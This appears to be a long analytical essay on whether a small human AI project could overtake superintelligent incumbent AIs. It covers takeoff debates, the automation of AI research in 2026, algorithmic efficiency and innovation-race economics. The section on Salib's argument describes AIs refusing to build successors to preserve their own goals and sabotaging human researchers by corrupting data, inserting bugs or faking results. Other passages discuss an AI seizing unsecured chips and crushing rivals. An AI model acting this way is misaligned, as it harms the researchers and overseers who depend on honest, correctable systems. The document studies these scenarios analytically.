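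This reply is strong when people do the copying, but much weaker when an AI does it. A newcomer that had already passed the human level could study the incumbents' products at machine speed, and would start with more clues than the incumbents had when they designed those products. But it would first have to reach that level, and then understand designs made by something much more capable. Even old ideas could be valuable to a newcomer that was far behind, because it would still have many of them to learn.

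### One project or the whole economy

The two sides in the best-known debate about takeoff also disagreed about how far ideas spread. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued on Hanson's blog about whether a single AI project could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few deep insights might allow a small team's AI to improve itself too quickly for anyone to copy it. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, spread across organisations that buy from and learn from one another. He argued that farming and industry had each transformed the world economy without any single farm or factory taking it over.

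Yudkowsky's side of the debate favours a newcomer less than it seems to. He argues that a small project could beat a large world, but that project competes with people and ordinary companies. Superintelligent incumbents would already have found the insights on which its rise depended, and would have much more hardware to use them on. If Hanson was right, a newcomer could keep learning from the incumbents, but it would be hard for anyone to get far ahead. To catch up with the incumbents and then dominate them, a newcomer would need ideas to spread freely until it drew level and then to stop spreading.

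### How much of AI research is automated in late 2026

AI companies now run a partial version of the recursive self-improvement loop. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

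On November 18, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, which measured how often agents succeeded without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

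Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. It distinguishes between carrying out a task, working out how to reach a goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. AI that could design its own successor would have to do all three.

Google DeepMind's statements about recursive self-improvement differ. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to increased computing power and investment. In the same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin announced that the company was starting the loop of recursive self-improvement, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini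 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). Six weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

These statements conflict less than they seem. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which has plainly begun. The safety report assessed whether overall progress had sped up. AI could be doing a large share of the work without speeding up progress if further improvements had become harder to find. Others use the term only for a more complete form of self-improvement. 凤凰网 also describes a survey by the company Gladstone AI, in which most of the researchers interviewed expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

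None of these figures gives a value for *r*. OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, but it can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on what happens at capabilities nobody has reached. But automation can favour the leader even without explosive growth. If the first company to automate its research made ten years of ordinary progress each year, a rival still working at human speed would fall nine years further behind every year.

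The spending figures are more informative about a newcomer's position because each researcher's agents need computing power, and experiments need more. OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as AI removes other bottlenecks. A human project with a few hidden chips could run few agents and test few of their ideas, so it would gain much less from this form of self-improvement than the incumbents did.

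### What a newcomer would need in order to overtake

Suppose a newcomer starts with a thousandth of the leader's capability and doubles it every year. If the leader also doubles every year, the newcomer never catches up. If the leader has stopped improving, because it has reached a ceiling or chosen not to build more capable successors, the newcomer catches up in about ten years, since a thousandfold gap is about ten doublings.

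A stolen design or published method that made the newcomer 32 times as capable would replace five of the ten doublings. But copying alone can only bring it up to the level of what it copies. To go further, it would have to combine what it borrowed with something the incumbents lacked, or use it while they weren't improving.

The newcomer could still catch up if it had a better curve, with a higher *k*, a higher *r* or shorter rounds of improvement. If it doubled twice a year and the leader once, it would catch up in ten years and then pull ahead. But if it had a thousandth of the leader's computing power and *p* were 0.5, its methods would have to be about 32 times as productive just to improve as fast as an equally capable leader. Such an advantage would probably have to come from a different design that the incumbents had missed or could not quickly adopt.

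## Could a new kind of AI design beat a larger incumbent?

The hope that a better design could make up for a lack of hardware rests on four claims:

1. Some possible AI designs are far more efficient than the ones the incumbents use.
2. Humans could find one of these designs before the incumbents do.
3. Its efficiency would outweigh the incumbents' advantage in hardware.
4. The incumbents could not copy it in time.

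All four conditions have to be true, but meeting one can make others harder to meet. If a few people with a few chips can discover and train a new design, a superintelligent rival can probably copy it with few resources.

### The brain as evidence of a better design

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw about 700. By the age of twenty, a person's brain has used roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run of Llama 3.1, a large language model that Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. At full power, the chips would have used about 6,000 times as much energy as the brain uses in those twenty years.

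The comparison is rough. Part of the brain's efficiency comes from its neurons, which differ physically from chips. A program that copied the brain's methods would still have to run on chips. Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, so a person does not learn from scratch.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which large language models lack, and that their developers make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He reasons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people used this same design, without modification, to invent farming,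 science and rockets.

He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch and run it at human speed. Once such a design did anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would require at most about 30 person-years of further research. That work might take two years, or almost no time.

The brain shows that a small device can produce human-level intelligence, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of Byrnes's case. His hardware estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works. A simple method can also take a long time to find and refine. A few dozen pages could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers needed many years to develop them.

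A bigger difficulty is that Byrnes describes a world without superintelligence, and he doesn't believe language models will ever reach it. If he is right, superintelligent incumbents must already use a brain-like design or something at least as good. A newcomer would then need another great improvement, and the brain is no evidence that another exists. Byrnes does think AI could go well beyond the human level through more neurons, higher speed, and copies that share what they learn. But the incumbents could make these improvements too, and more neurons would need more hardware.

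The brain is stronger evidence that a newcomer could beat a larger incumbent if Byrnes is wrong about language models, because the incumbents might then be enormous, wasteful systems that became superintelligent through scale. But they could also read the 100,000 or so papers on the brain that he expects to speed up the work once someone understands the basic method.

### Improvements that work only at scale

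Humans would still have to find the design first. Byrnes concedes that profitable fields rarely see sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet proved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The example still supports his point that people can miss important ideas for a long time, but AI helped to find this one.

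Finding a better AI design also takes experiments, and small experiments may not reveal which ideas are best. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, described a test of this in a guest post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His team reviewed the published history of several families of language models and sorted past advances into two groups. Scale-independent advances help small models as well as large ones. Scale-dependent advances need a lot of computing power to be useful, and at small scale they help little or even do harm.

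The team then added some of these advances to a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of the full 1.5 billion. They measured how much less computation the model needed with each advance to predict text equally well. Three scale-independent advances together made the model about 3.5 times as efficient. One steadies training, one represents word order, and one moves data through the chip more efficiently. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training at this size. Earlier studies estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain in efficiency.

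His team tested only one small model, so the large-scale figures come from other people's work. The test also left out reinforcement learning and the methods that let a model reason at length before answering.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352 times. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the advances between 2012 and 2023 together made training about 3,360 times as efficient at that scale, but less than 100 times as efficient at small scale. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the larger gain comes from two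 changes whose benefits grow with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, but they agree with Josephson's finding.

If future advances follow the same pattern, a newcomer with little hardware will gain less from a good idea than an incumbent would, and it may never learn that the idea is good. Some methods might look worse than existing ones at small scale and pull ahead only in training runs too large for the newcomer's hardware. An incumbent could test thousands of seemingly unpromising ideas at that scale.

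The Chinese company DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because it was short of chips only by the standards of the largest companies. Export controls did limit its access to the best chips, and the final training run of its V3 model used weaker chips than Llama 3.1's and took 2.788 million chip-hours, about an eleventh as many. But V3 had 671 billion parameters, and Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques themselves depended on scale.

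Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If Davidson is right, a newcomer is more likely to spot a good design. But superintelligent researchers would presumably also be better than humans at predicting what will work.

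Byrnes would say that none of this applies to the design he expects. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that a brain-like AI would need so little computing power that people could test new versions far more quickly than language models. That would remove much of the newcomer's disadvantage in recognising a good idea. Incumbents would still have an advantage in the search, because those with a thousand times the hardware could run a thousand times as many tests.

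### A discovery that took 27 years

A recent result in computer science offers evidence for both sides. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With *n* variables, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some constant *c* above zero. Better methods could shrink the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to *n*.

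The hypothesis is false. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same Monday in October that their AI models had disproved it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slower than any fixed multiple of *n*.

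Experts had missed a large theoretical improvement for 27 years, and finding it did not take an enormous effort, which is encouraging for a newcomer. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Training that model took far more computing power, but a small group with access to a good enough AI could have run the search.

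On the other side, AI made the discovery twice. Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent, and OpenAI's paper is dated October 25. If a third group had found the algorithm earlier that month and kept it secret, it would have lost its advantage within weeks. Understanding spread quickly once the result was public. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another, an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that appeared about a month later. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas but used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

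The discovery also gave no one new practical power. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best theoretical speed simply tries every combination unless the variables and clauses number at least 2<sup>131071</sup>, a figure with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for solving these problems in practice. The case therefore shows that large theoretical improvements can stay hidden for decades, but not that large practical ones do. Practical improvements may be less likely to escape notice, because companies and researchers have spent much more effort looking for them.

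### How much efficiency would be enough?

If the incumbents have a thousand times as much computing power, a newcomer must use its own a thousand times as efficiently to train an equally capable system, and if they have a million times as much, it must be a million times as efficient. The table compares these gains with the whole field's progress between 2012 and 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate multiplied efficiency by 3,360 at large scale and by about 76 at small scale. Each repeat of that progress would multiply efficiency by the same factor again.

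| Incumbents' advantage in computing power | Doublings of efficiency needed | Repeats of 2012–2023 at large scale | Repeats of 2012–2023 at small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A newcomer with only small machines would therefore need larger gains than the whole field made at that scale in eleven years, and the incumbents would have to miss all of them. Even the transformer's 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 would not close a thousandfold gap. Byrnes's brain-like design might close it, because he expects it to be more capable than the language models of 2022 with a thousand times less training. But superintelligent incumbents would probably have improved a great deal on those models.

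The newcomer's design would also have to need little computing power to run, not just to train, or the incumbents could still run far more copies. If *p* is 0.5, as in the earlier example, a newcomer facing incumbents with a million times its computing power would need research methods a thousand times as productive as theirs to keep pace.

A smaller gain could still make the newcomer dangerous, because ability rises slowly with computing power. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, a thousand times more computing power cuts the avoidable error only about in half. If a newcomer's design made up for all but a factor of ten of the gap in computing power, its avoidable error would be about 24% higher than the incumbents'. Nobody knows how much that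 difference would matter in a conflict between superintelligent systems, but it might be small enough for the newcomer to be a serious opponent.

### How long before the incumbents copied it?

Suppose a new design is a thousand times as efficient as the incumbents' and its inventors have a thousandth of their computing power. The two sides are roughly equal until the incumbents adopt the design, which restores their thousandfold advantage. If the efficiency gain grows with scale, their advantage becomes larger than before. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers increased efficiency about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and 352 times at the scale of 2023. A newcomer working at the smaller scale would get less than a quarter of the gain available at the larger one.

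The newcomer would have to gain a lasting advantage, such as control of much more hardware, before this happened. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence of the new kind could do so. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as unsecured chips and profitable trades that nobody has made. He argues that when a new design goes from useless to superintelligent within two years, it finds vast free energy and can crush or outbid every weaker AI.

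This works well against today's world but much less well against superintelligent incumbents. Byrnes himself notes that free energy depends on competence, since an environment that offers nothing to a mediocre AI may offer a great deal to a superintelligent one. The incumbents would have had years to secure the chips and make the trades. A newcomer might find opportunities they had overlooked, but only if it were better at finding them, and matching the incumbents' efficiency wouldn't make it better.

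The new design would need few resources, which would help the incumbents catch up. Bostrom points out that a rival needs time to switch to a superior approach, but this delay matters most when the rival has to rebuild an enormous system. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to go from random settings to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks, so incumbents that learned the method could quickly train their own version and run it on hardware they already had. A design that needed a completely different kind of chip would slow them down more, because their existing chips would be less useful. But the newcomer would also need a way to make the new chips, which is much harder for a small group than writing software.

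The newcomer could not easily stay ahead by refining its design, either. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as some evidence that people working on one kind of AI soon get close to the best it can do. If so, a newcomer might quickly get most of the benefit of its new design, but so would an incumbent that copied it.

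Secrecy could prolong the period of equality. The incumbents would have to discover the project or find the design themselves, and a design that ran on a few graphics cards would be unusually easy to hide. Publishing the idea first, as many AI researchers do, would lose this advantage.

### Would the incumbents all miss the same ideas?

The best argument for the newcomer is that the incumbents might share blind spots. If they learned from similar data by similar methods, they might all overlook the same ideas, and extra hardware would only let them search the same places more thoroughly. Suppose each of ten incumbents has a 50% chance of missing a particular design. All ten would miss it about once in a thousand cases if their failures were independent, but half the time if they always missed the same things.

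The results of October 2026 are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis at nearly the same time, as one would expect if similar training gave them similar strengths. But the problem was famous, and any sufficiently capable AI might have solved it. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a release earlier that month in which OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems but failed on more than 90% of those it tried. These failures could be blind spots, or the problems could be very hard. The release also included a faster method for multiplying matrices, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Such methods have usually been too cumbersome to use, but the result shows that AI is already finding improvements in mathematics closely related to how it works.

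Incumbents could reduce the risk by training some systems on different data or with different designs, and they would have the hardware to do it. Humans would probably use AI tools in their search, and tools that had learned from the same material as the incumbents might miss the same ideas. The best reason to expect something different from humans is that their minds work differently, although incumbents could read whatever they published.

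Researchers could test for shared blind spots by giving models from several developers the same unsolved problems and checking whether they fail on the same ones more often than the problems' difficulty would predict. They could also train models only on material from before a known breakthrough, such as the transformer in 2017. If models from different developers all failed to find it while trying many worse ideas, that would strengthen the case that a newcomer with a new design could beat an incumbent.

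People could also track which problems humans solve after AI systems have failed to, and whether the solutions use ideas that no AI had proposed. Fortnow no longer predicts what AI will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. If AI systems searched hard for a proof and a human then found one using such techniques, that would be strong evidence that the systems share a blind spot.

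## Would incumbents leave an opening by holding back?

A newcomer that can't improve faster than the incumbents might still catch up if the incumbents slowed down or stopped improving. They might hold back because further improvement would gain them little, or because they feared what a more capable successor would do to them. Economists have studied the first reason in companies since the 1960s, while the second is specific to AI.

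### What a monopolist gains from a better method

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist or a company in a competitive market has more reason to invent a cheaper way of making a product. He concluded that the competitive company does. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains why. A monopolist that adopts a new method gives up the profit from its old one, so it gains only the increase. A competitive company has little or no such profit to lose. Jean Tirole later called this the replacement effect. Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no threat from rivals and that the inventor could permanently stop everyone else from using the invention.

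In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that could lose its monopoly if a rival gets an invention first. The monopolist may outspend the rival to prevent this, even if the rival is better at research. Economists call this preemption.

Take a monopolist that earns 100 a year and would earn 120 with a better method. If an entrant got the method instead, the two would compete, and the entrant would earn 50 while the old monopolist earned 30.

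| Situation | Monopolist with the invention | Monopolist without it | Monopolist's gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | 120 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| A rival will otherwise succeed | 120 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| A rival will otherwise succeed, and the old method becomes worthless | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The monopolist gains less from the invention than an entrant would, unless a rival is about to succeed. In that case the monopolist gains more, because one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined (120 versus 80).

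Economists call an invention drastic if the old method can't compete with it at all, as in the bottom row. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the entrant invests more than the monopolist in a drastic invention if nobody knows when the discovery will come. The monopolist earns 100 for every year that passes without a discovery, so its own research is likely to end that income sooner, while the entrant has no such income to lose. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises her result as showing that preemption is strongest when the invention is not drastic.

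If control of resources takes the place of profit, a newcomer that overtook the incumbents would be a drastic invention, since it could leave them with nothing. Reinganum's result then suggests that the newcomer would try harder. But effort matters less when resources are so unequal. An incumbent with a thousand times the newcomer's resources can devote ten times as much to research by using 1% of what it has, even if the newcomer devotes everything it has.

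Arrow's result also depends on patents, but no court could stop a superintelligence from using a human invention. Gilbert concludes that without exclusive rights, more competition generally weakens the incentive to innovate. Large companies also gain more from better production methods because they apply them to more output, and he finds modest evidence for this. A 1% gain in efficiency frees ten chips for the owner of a thousand and ten thousand for the owner of a million. Incumbents would therefore have a reason to keep improving even without a rival, unless they had run out of uses for more computing power.

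Incumbents and entrants might also make a deal. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argued that if inventors can sell their patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race and preemptive patenting never occurs. For example, if an invention is worth 50 to the entrant and 90 to the monopolist, both gain from a sale at 70. Incumbent AIs might similarly offer the builders of a new design more than they could hope to gain by competing, but the builders would have to trust the incumbents to pay for the design instead of taking it.

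### When a follower keeps trying

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for a patent that would not repay the costs of both. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the follower does. The leader won't quit after that, so the follower would lose money by staying. The follower drops out even though it might have had almost as good a chance of winning, because it could never become the favourite.

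Fudenberg and colleagues then give the follower two ways to leapfrog the leader. In one, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can develop the final product. A lucky follower may make that invention first and become the favourite, and the old leader may drop out. A newcomer that found a fundamentally better AI design would be in a similar position.

The other way is to make progress that the leader doesn't see in time. In this version, a firm can take one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it learns of its rival's move only in the next period. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, because the leader would see it catching up before it could draw level. The leader then takes one step per period, which is slower but cheaper. If the firms can observe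 each other twice as often, even a follower one step behind gives up.

Incumbents with a wide lead would have strong reason to save resources by developing more slowly. In the model this is safe because a distant follower quits, but people might keep building AI out of fear, conviction or curiosity when a company would have given up. Even so, the newcomer can catch up only until the incumbents notice and speed up. If it doubles its capability every year and they check once a year, it gains only one of the ten or so doublings needed to close a thousandfold gap.

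### Why an AI might refuse to build its successor

Incumbents might also hold back out of fear. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to build better versions of themselves would have good reasons not to. He bases this on the standard argument that advanced AI threatens humans.

That case rests on three claims: a capable AI can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and it is very hard to make sure a new AI gets the goals its makers intend. Salib takes these claims as given and points out that none of them requires the maker to be human. An AI that built a more capable AI with different goals would create a dangerous competitor.

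Salib thinks an AI that copied its own training objective into its successor would often fail to align it, although this option might seem to make the task easier for an AI than for humans. If the objective rewards an AI only for paper clips it makes itself, the copy would reward the successor only for the successor's own paper clips, and the two would compete for metal.

An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in an environment where keys were scarce. They then gave it twice as many keys as it needed, and it still collected them all before opening the last chest. A successor trained on the same objective as the original AI could likewise end up with a goal the original would strongly oppose. The original couldn't easily copy its real goals into the successor instead, because they would be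 spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read.

Salib then argues that an AI would recognise this danger before it was able to remove the danger. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. Aligning that successor is harder, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. An AI could gain the three abilities (improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning its successors) in six orders, and only three of these lead to immediate, unlimited self-improvement. In all three, the AI learns to align its successors before it recognises the danger, which Salib considers unlikely. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time near the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

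The remaining premise is that AIs could stop together. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than humans do because they could show one another their code and predict the behaviour of exact copies of themselves, and because there might be few of them.

Evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against the prediction. GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should fear a more capable AI, yet later models do a large share of the research on their own successors. This evidence is weak because people assign and supervise that work. But it suggests that an AI will hold back only if it understands the danger, cares whether its present goals survive, and is free to refuse.

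The argument also makes superintelligent incumbents harder to explain. If AIs stop improving themselves near the human level, something must have taken the incumbents past it. They may have learned to align their successors, or may never have cared about preserving their goals, and in both cases they have no reason to stop now. Or humans may have built them directly, in which case they could still face the problem of aligning their successors, though Salib expects superhuman AIs to solve it sooner than humans would.

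### Could an incumbent improve safely?

An incumbent could become more powerful without designing a new mind, by running more copies of itself or by running on faster chips. Salib objects that copies may compete with one another, that large groups often behave in ways their members didn't intend, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. He also says an AI might have to build a chip factory, which humans could notice. That last objection doesn't apply to incumbents that already own the factories. The other risks are real, but probably smaller than those of training a more capable system from scratch. An incumbent that stopped improving its intelligence could therefore still extend its lead in hardware.

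An incumbent could also solve the alignment problem first. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib opposes this view. The article also suggests that an AI built by today's methods might work out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself, so unreadable goals would no longer be an obstacle. Salib agrees that an AI would resume improving once it could do so safely, so the disagreement is largely about how long that would take. An incumbent might shorten the wait by building successors only slightly more capable than itself and testing each one at length, although small errors could add up over many generations.

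Competition could also prevent a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Rival incumbents might face the same pressure. Salib suggests that this may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone is willing to stop if all the others do, but nobody wants to be the only one. If so, better ways to verify one another's plans could be enough to sustain an agreement. A newcomer that refused to join could end the agreement, and the incumbents would start improving again.

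### Would a reckless project gain ground?

A reckless newcomer has an advantage over cautious incumbents because it has less to lose. Suppose an incumbent controls 99% of the resources it wants. Building a better successor would get it the last 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the successor has other goals and takes everything. The incumbent would end up with 90% on average, so it does better to keep its 99%. A newcomer that controls 1% and could reach 5% by taking the same risk would end up with 4.5% on average, so it should go ahead. This is the replacement effect again, with the added risk of betrayal by the successor.

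The newcomer's progress would give the incumbent more reason to build a successor. If a successor with the right goals would keep the incumbent safe from the newcomer, waiting is better only while the newcomer has less than about a 9% chance of taking everything. Above that, the incumbent should accept the risk and build the successor. Its caution would therefore leave an opening only if it didn't notice the newcomer or underestimated the danger.

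The incumbent could also interfere with the human project, which might be much safer for it than building a successor. Salib expects that AIs afraid of more capable systems might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce fake results that lead nowhere. Another motive he gives is that people usually stop running old models once they have better ones. That motive would hardly apply to incumbents that control their own hardware.

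The newcomer would face Salib's problem too. Its human makers could improve it without its consent, but only as far as humans can take AI research. Beyond that point, it would have to build its own successors, and it might become cautious while still far behind the incumbents. To overtake them, it would have to be indifferent to its successors' goals, be willing to gamble, or have solved alignment. If it needed ten generations and each had a 10% chance of losing the original goals, those goals would survive only about 35% of the time. Losing them would be bad for the newcomer, but the incumbents would still face its successors.

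### How long a pause would have to last

If the incumbents stop completely, the newcomer catches up only if the pause lasts as long as it needs to cover their lead at its own speed. In the earlier example, where the newcomer has a thousandth of the incumbents' computing power, it would need about three decades to match one year of their progress. A pause to solve alignment would probably be much shorter than that if the researchers were superintelligent. The newcomer has a better chance if alignment can't be solved and the incumbents stop for good.

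A partial pause gives a follower even less of an opening. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, or parameters, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects that include alignment. People made this decision, but their reason resembled Salib's, because they weren't yet sure enough of what they were about to build.

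Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. At that rate, if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would lose about twelve weeks of progress at its old pace.

But Anthropic continued research and development during the delay, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The figure doesn't directly measure how much ground a rival would gain, but it shows that a delay in training may achieve little while research goes on. An incumbent that paused in the same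 way could collect improvements and use them once a newcomer came close.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait itself because the rule slows one generation after another. The total delay is still modest because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If an incumbent's development resembled the forecasting model, testing each successor for two months before relying on it would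 give a newcomer months to catch up, but not years.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This argument for preemption is strongest when a rival is close. Incumbents that saw no rival would have less reason to hurry and could safely pause for much longer.

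## How quickly do AI developers lose their leads today?

Pausing is dangerous for a leader only if rivals are close enough to use the time to catch up. AI companies' releases provide the only direct measurements of how closely rivals follow a leader in AI, although the leading models are not superintelligent and their developers all sell access to them to rivals.

### The falling cost of a level someone has already reached

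Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train an AI to a level that another AI has already reached. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run that needs 9,000 chips this year needs 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in computing power.

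Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leader's model and already knows that the goal is reachable. Catch-up is also easier to measure, because researchers need only a release date, a test score and an estimate of the computing power used in training. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to guess what people in an earlier year would have achieved with far more computing power than they had at the time.

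The traditional estimate is that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about 3-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues (2024) found for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI derives a slightly lower figure, 2.2-fold, from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on transformers and older networks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, gives a much higher one. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores the author trusts most falls about 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure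 is between 2 and 200.

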